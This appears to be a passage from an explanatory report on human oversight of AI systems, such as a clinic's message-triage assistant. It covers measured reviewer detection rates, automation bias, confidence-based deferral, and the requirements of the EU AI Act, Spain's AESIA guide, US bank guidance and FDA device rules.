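When the detection rate is high, overestimating it slightly can lead to much more harm than expected. If a clinic believes its nurses catch 99% of errors but they catch only 90%, they miss 10% instead of 1%, and the clinic will have ten times the harm it planned for.

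A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose nurses catch 90% of obvious errors, such as a routine label on a message about crushing chest pain, but only 40% of plausible ones, such as a routine label on a message that blames the pain on heartburn. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 65%. If a new version of the assistant makes fewer obvious errors, so that 80% of its errors are plausible, the average falls to 50%, even though the nurses are as careful as before.

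Stress can have the same effect. Without a check, the clinic had 0.45 severe harms a year from clean messages and 2.00 from stressed ones. People also overlook buried symptoms, so nurses might catch 90% of the errors on clean messages but only 50% on stressed ones. About 1.05 severe harms a year would then remain, just over the limit. If the clinic had tested its nurses only on clean messages, it would have expected about 0.25.

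The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change a correct label to a wrong one, so a test of reviewers should count those changes too.

### How many errors people catch

Researchers usually measure how well people catch a model's errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers gave half the physicians advice that contained serious errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points.

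The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group offered error-free advice and 76.1% in the group offered advice with planted errors in some cases. The second group also had three cases with sound advice. If they did as well on those as the first group did, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That isn't quite the rate at which physicians detected errors, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, and the rest may never have seen the errors.

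In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer each of 16 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing the answer from a system that cites medical sources, built on Llama 4 Scout. The study did not randomise participants. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the system was usually right. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (64.6%).

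That figure is too high for the clinic's calculation because it leaves out another 44 decisions in which the physician and the system were both wrong from the start. Judging by the study's counts, none of these ended with a correct answer. Physicians therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice (34%), down from 48 before they saw the advice.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers.

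Omissions are also easy to miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions they were checking for. It also cites a study in which twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

The last column of the table shows the failure rate the clinic could tolerate if its nurses did equally well.

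| Reviewers and errors | Design | Errors caught | Clinic's tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians given wrong answers, Chanda and colleagues | Same people before and after advice, 92 decisions | 34% | 0.15% |
| Programmers checking hidden defects, Dissanayake and colleagues | Laboratory experiment, 71 tasks | 39% | 0.17% |
| Clinicians checking for omissions | Review beside the source document | 50% | 0.20% |
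| Radiologists checking for missing words | Twelve readers | 62% | 0.26% |

On these figures, a human check would let the clinic tolerate about 1.5 to 2.6 times as many failures, not ten times as many. Choosing between two queues is simpler than checking a program, so nurses might catch more failures, but the clinic would have to measure how many they catch before it relaxed its limit.

### Why reviewers miss errors

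Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

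Supporting evidence can make the problem worse. When physicians in Chanda's study thought that none of the citations supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is much too large to attribute to chance. Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. Deference also grows as an answer becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

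Reviewers are often confident even when they have missed something. Dissanayake's participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had left a defect in place. A clinic therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking how confident they are.

#### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers observed it in simulated airport screening and in real breast cancer screening. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgements did not help in that experiment, because a majority vote repeats any mistake that most of the voters make.

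The clinic's errors are much rarer than that. With 2.45 mishandled critical messages among 100,000 a year, a nurse who read every message would see about one in every 40,000. By contrast, half the cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammograms had planted errors. The nurse would therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in such experiments, unless the clinic's errors are much easier to spot.

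A better model may also improve safety less than expected, because people may catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. If an update halves the assistant's failure rate, but nurses come to trust the assistant and catch 60% of its failures instead of 80%, the number of severe harms stays the same.

Noticing a mistake may restore people's attention only briefly. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller.

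#### Workload

Checking every message for 30 seconds would take the clinic 833 hours a year. If nurses fall behind, they have to read faster or leave messages waiting, which would bring back the delays the assistant was supposed to prevent. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithm oversight, says that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the program.

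#### Improving detection

Better design can improve human oversight. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal can only warn physicians about errors that the rating models recognise.

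The clinic could also plant known errors among the real messages and count how many its nurses catch. This would measure the detection rate under normal workload and might keep nurses more alert. The planted errors should include plausible errors and errors in stressed messages, and someone must remove them before they affect a patient. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the measured rate will again be too high.

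### Passing uncertain cases to a person

With deferral, the system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, gives the usual rule, under which the system acts only if the model's confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

- Coverage is the share of all cases that the model handles.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it handles.

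Raising the confidence threshold makes a model answer fewer questions, and it usually gets a smaller share of them wrong. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows this for Qwen-7B, a small model, on questions about common misconceptions. When the model answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about, it got 37.5% of them wrong. When it answered only the top 50%, it got 25.7% wrong.

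The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

Good calibration, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, doesn't by itself show which tasks an agent should pass to a human. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while the ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of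 the newest models did worse than older ones.

#### When stress spoils confidence

Suppose an assistant mishandles 10 of 1,000 critical messages, and the clinic has a nurse handle the messages the assistant is least confident about. The table shows how many errors remain among the messages the assistant handles alone.

| Share passed to a nurse | Errors left if confidence is informative | Errors left if stress has made it uninformative |
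|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 1 | 7 |

In the last column, the assistant is as confident about its wrong labels as about its right ones. Passing 10% of the messages to a nurse then removes only 10% of the errors, as random selection would. A fixed confidence threshold can do even worse, because fewer messages reach a nurse when stress raises the assistant's confidence.

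Image models have failed in this way. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and blur. As the disturbances grew worse, leaving out the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy less and eventually not at all, and for the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) adapts language models' deferral to shifted data, but its error rates still exceeded the chosen limit in some tests. The clinic should therefore measure deferral separately under each stressor. It could also add rules that don't depend on confidence, such as passing on every message longer than 300 words.

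#### What deferral does to the reviewer

Deferral also changes which cases people see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all cases to people, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases with the condition.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix, probably because people expect a more even mix and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers. This is the reverse of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. It is unclear which effect would dominate among nurses, but either would make their accuracy on ordinary messages a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones, which are also likely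 to be harder.

### The argument from autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An erratic suggestion from a coding assistant is only annoying if a programmer reviews it before using it, but the mistakes of a customer service agent that issues refunds by itself take effect immediately. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, which are still far from reliable, to human review.

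The oversight formula supports the direction of this argument, but how much oversight raises the acceptable failure rate depends on the detection rate. If programmers catch 39% of hidden defects, a supervised agent can introduce only about 1.6 times as many as an unsupervised one for the same harm. The multiple could be much larger for errors that are easy to see and undo. Many organisations already depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

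Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. As a result, he says, the policies give false reassurance and make flawed systems look legitimate. He says they also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility, because the blame for a bad decision can fall on the person who approved it. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight "as a panacea".

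Green would instead place the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

Overseers do sometimes catch errors. Green's own paper discusses child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were more likely to override a risk score when it was wrong. The trial with traffic lights also suggests that better design can improve oversight. And people can benefit from a model even if they are poor at catching its errors, as the physicians in Chanda's study did.

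These replies answer the claim that oversight never works, but they don't justify assuming that it works in a particular clinic. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with Rabanser's argument, in which the detection rate determines how much less reliable a supervised system may be. Until the clinic has measured its detection rate, it should assume the rate is zero and keep the limit of 0.1%. This also removes the incentive Green fears, because adding a nominal reviewer would not make a weak assistant acceptable.

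### What Article 14 expects of overseers

The current version of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which is close to Rabanser's principle. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

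As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

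For the clinic, this would mean that nurses know which messages the assistant handles badly, can move a message to the other queue, and can switch the assistant off. They would also need time to do these things.

Knowing about over-reliance is a weak safeguard by itself. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on AI and still did much worse when given flawed advice. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could supply warnings, training materials and an override button without anyone knowing how many errors the overseers catch.

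For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second nurse reviewing outputs would help the clinic too, but less than multiplying the two nurses' average miss rates suggests. If each nurse catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of plausible ones, both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 36% of the plausible ones. When the two kinds are equally common, the tolerable failure rate is about 0.54%. Wrongly assuming that all errors are equally hard to spot would give 0.82%.

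*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether oversight works. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but someone has to test nurses with wrong labels to find out whether they notice them at the end of a long shift.

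## What laws and standards require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor American guidance for banks sets a maximum failure rate for language models. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to choose numerical thresholds before testing. Regulators do set numerical requirements for some narrow products, such as rapid flu tests.

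### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. The second covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, when those laws require an outside assessment. The rules apply to the finished system, not to the language model inside it, so Articles 9 and 15 don't apply to a recipe chatbot even if it runs on the same model as a triage tool.

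Article 9 deals with risk. The provider of a high-risk system must:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse.
3. Reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control the rest.
4. Test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

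The Act requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the provider is the first to judge.

One of the hospital's pass criteria required 95% confidence that its assistant would miss fewer than 1% of urgent messages under each moderate stressor. This has the form Article 9 requires, with a metric (the miss rate), a threshold and a probability. But a 20% limit would also have that form. An authority could object that 20% does not suit emergency triage, but the Act gives no figure to support that objection.

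Article 9 of the EU AI Act is stricter about precautions. It requires risks to be reduced "as far as technically feasible", with no exception for cost, whereas the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable allows cost to be considered. A company that supplied both the clinic's assistant and its web form would therefore struggle to justify leaving out a separate box for the main symptom.

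Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. That wording seems to cover both a patient's bad spelling and a database that stops responding. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to comply. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks.

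The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A clinic might learn from the instructions that buried symptoms raise the miss rate. But no article lists the stressors a provider must test, so a provider that tested only typing errors might have nothing to declare about buried symptoms.

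Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* interprets this as an acknowledgement that these do not yet exist. A large provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### New dates, and who enforces the rules

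The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the main reasons were delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

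The clinic's assistant could belong to both groups if it counted as both an emergency triage tool and a medical device. Its provider would then follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. Planning for the earlier date would be safest.

Under the regulation's grace period, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A triage assistant launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without being tested against thresholds set in advance. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change, although the regulation's explanation of the rule gives no examples. If so, the grace period gives companies a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

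The Commission may limit how far specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to regulated products where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so a medical device company cannot yet be sure which parts of Article 15 it will have to meet.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system before sale, and authorities can investigate afterwards. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, as do many medical devices. The supervisor depends partly on who made the underlying model:

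- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises a system when one company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. There are exceptions, particularly for sectors with their own supervisors.
- National authorities supervise most other systems, including those that a start-up builds on another company's model.

Different authorities could therefore supervise two hiring tools that run on the same language model. If a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

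Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more room to decide how hard they look for missed urgent messages.

### The unfinished European standards

Technical standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into something a company can follow. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Companies don't have to use them. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

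So far, one of these standards has reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, the first standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. The standard covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work, and a well-organised provider can still sell an assistant that misses too many urgent messages.

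The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is probably more relevant to which risks are acceptable. It was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

The prEN 18229 series covers accuracy and robustness, but sources number its parts differently. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency gave the title of Part 2 as "Accuracy and Robustness". According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 now covers transparency. The record from DIN, the German standards body, is also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* and still gives the old title for Part 2, but its summary describes transparency. The most likely explanation is that the committee moved accuracy and robustness into parts of their own.

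| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | German project began on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | German project began on 4 August 2026 |

The first row comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the last two from DIN.

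The work is well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The robustness part became a separate German project only in August 2026, so it will almost certainly miss that target. EN 18286 took three months to take legal effect after adoption. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the robustness standard by the start of September 2027 for it to take effect before the December deadline.

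Even a finished standard may not set a numerical threshold. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as containing concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that covers both hiring tools and emergency triage can require a sound testing method, but it can hardly set one failure rate for both. *Lost in Vagueness* makes a similar criticism of the international 24029 series and expresses doubt that general standards alone can give providers clear enough requirements.

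### Spain's test with 5% of the words changed

Until the standards arrive, providers have to rely on official advice. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has a guide to robustness that grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding. One of its examples is a system that classifies complaints as true or false. The most serious error is to label a true complaint as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The provider tests the system as follows:

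1. Select equal numbers of true and false complaints from the test data.
2. Take a broad, general list of Spanish words.
3. Use the list to make new versions of each complaint, with 5% of the words changed at random.
4. Compare the system's response to the new versions with its response to the originals.

In a complaint of 200 words, ten would change. This is easy to do and repeat, but it doesn't reliably preserve meaning. A random word could replace "not" or "knife", which might change the correct label or make it unclear. Human reviewers rejected some of the careful edits in FLUKE, and random replacement would surely do worse. The example doesn't include a human check of the altered complaints.

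The example also has no pass mark. If the system relabels 4 of 100 true complaints as false after the change, the provider would have to set its own limit to decide whether that is good enough.

In another example, a company builds a system that helps decide which employees to promote. The design team sets thresholds for four properties, including stability and sensitivity, and tests the system on data that was not used in training. The team repeats this process until the system is robust enough. This is a reasonable way to develop a product, but proving that the system works would require a final test on data the team has not seen.

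AESIA gives more useful advice on handling robustness failures. The provider should document the limits of acceptable performance, give the organisation using the system a way to monitor whether it stays within them, and have the system alert someone when it doesn't. If nobody responds within a safe time, the system should shut down automatically. The promotion system also lists employees about whom it has less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps before anyone loses a promotion because of them.

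A shutdown is safe only if something else takes over. If the clinic's assistant stopped at night and no nurse was reading the messages, urgent messages would go unanswered. The clinic would need staff ready or would need to tell patients to phone instead.

AESIA also mentions an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep each dose within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Those limits come from medical knowledge about insulin and apply whatever the AI's inputs. Language models seldom have such a simple limit on their output, but an assistant that suggests doses could have one.

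### American banks

In April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk since 2011. The new guidance, issued by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI and statistical models, such as one that predicts how many borrowers will default, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to use their own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for those systems.

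For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 refers to the bank's own performance thresholds. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and 3% do. Whether the bank should adjust or rebuild the model depends on how large a gap it has decided to accept. The guidance recommends several ways to find such problems:

- The bank should usually validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely.
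- Independent experts should challenge the model, and they need enough standing in the bank to get it changed.
- The bank should validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.
- It should look for risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data.

The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

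Because of this exclusion, SR 26-2 may cover only part of a system. Suppose a language model reads applicants' pay slips and passes their incomes to an ordinary credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model and the quality of its inputs, but not the language model. If the language model misreads poor scans, the bank may notice only that some of the credit model's data is wrong. It would do better to test the two models together with poor scans, as the hospital should test its web form and queues along with its assistant. In the EU, AI that scores people's credit is high-risk, so from December 2027 the whole of a new system like this, including the language model, would have to meet Articles 9 and 15.

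### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. Its 2024 and 2025 guidance on AI devices sets no general maximum failure rate. Manufacturers propose their own performance targets, and for devices that need review, FDA staff see the targets and the evidence before any patient depends on the device. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report results for separate groups of patients and include a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

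Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can ask it to authorise planned changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer describes each change, the tests the updated device must pass and the risks involved. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. This works less well for a device built on another company's language model, because that company may change the model in ways the manufacturer did not plan.

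The FDA's advisers discussed devices that use generative AI in November 2024. How to monitor AI devices was still an open question in September 2025, when the agency asked the public how to measure their performance in real use and detect when it gets worse.

The FDA sets minimum accuracy figures for some narrow types of product. It tightened its rules for rapid flu tests in 2017 because some missed too many infections. When compared with a molecular laboratory test, a rapid test that detects viral proteins must agree on at least 80% of positive samples and 95% of negative ones. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals must be at least 70% and 90%, respectively.

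The second condition stops a poor test from passing a small trial by luck. A flu test that detects 40 of 50 infections reaches 80%, but it fails because the lower end of the interval is about 67%. A test that detects 80 of 100 passes because the lower end is about 71%.

Flu tests are easier to regulate than language models because they answer one question and can be checked against a trusted laboratory method. An assistant that only sorts messages into two queues is fairly similar, provided clinicians can agree on which messages are urgent.

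### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who sets the threshold | What evidence is due | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses in Annex III | The provider, before testing | Risk assessment, test results and declared accuracy | Usually the provider before sale, and authorities afterwards |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | The provider, within any limits in product law | The same, combined with the evidence that product law requires | An outside body where product law requires one |
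| AESIA's guide | The provider's design team | Test plan, results and monitoring | Nobody, because the guide is only advice |
| SR 26-2, excluding generative and agentic AI | The bank | Validation, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and monitoring | The bank's own or outside experts |
| FDA, AI devices that need review | The manufacturer, subject to review | Test results and, for planned updates, pass criteria | The FDA before sale |
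| FDA, rapid flu tests | The FDA | Agreement with a reference test, with confidence intervals | The FDA before sale |

NIST's voluntary framework and the medical device standard ISO 14971 also let the organisation set the threshold. The important difference between most of these rules is therefore whether an outsider sees the threshold before the system is used.

### Whether providers should set their own thresholds

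There are sound technical reasons to let providers set the numerical threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should exclude some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, whereas a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A single accuracy limit would not suit both systems. The stressors that matter also differ. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecasts.

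AI is also hard to measure in a standard way. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes this partly to AI's random behaviour and dependence on data. A limit of 1% means little until someone also specifies the test messages, the stressors, the number of runs and who decides the correct labels. If a regulator published these details, developers could train their models on the test, and the scores would stop being informative.

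The main counterargument is that a provider has a financial reason to choose a limit its product already meets. Suppose one company sets a limit of 0.1% for critical messages and another sets 1%, and each assistant only just meets its limit. Both companies can truthfully say their product passed. If nobody at the clinic checked the labels, the first assistant would cause an average of one severe harm a year and the second ten. The clinic could see the difference only if both companies had reported the same metric under the same stressors, which the Act doesn't require.

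Vague rules can also hurt honest providers. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that such rules place a heavy burden of interpretation on companies and lead to arbitrary choices. A company might spend a year testing to a limit that one country's authority accepts and another's rejects. The European Union acknowledges a risk of "divergent interpretation" between member states and sees timely standards and guidance as a way to reduce it.

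The presumption of conformity could make a lax threshold harder to challenge. If the robustness standard only required providers to choose a threshold and document it, a provider with a weak threshold could follow the standard and claim the presumption. The authority would then have to prove that the threshold was inappropriate, without an official figure to compare it with. How hard such a challenge would be therefore depends largely on whether the drafters include minimum requirements for choosing stressors and justifying limits.

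*Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards to define terms and principles, and separate standards for each domain to identify the relevant risks and the best ways to test for them. Providers could also draw on a shared collection of methods and benchmarks, and add new ones as the technology changes. The proposal would make products easier to compare and keep the guidance current, but it would not settle how many failures are acceptable.

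A regulator could also set thresholds for a few narrow and dangerous uses, as the FDA did for flu tests. A rule for emergency messages could state the minimum share of urgent messages an assistant must catch, the stressors it must withstand and the required level of confidence. An independent body could keep the test messages secret. Regulators can't do this for every use of a language model, but that is little reason not to do it where the task is simple and a mistake can kill someone. In the meantime, a clinic can ask a provider what thresholds it set, when it set them and how the assistant performed under each stressor, and then write its own limit into the contract.
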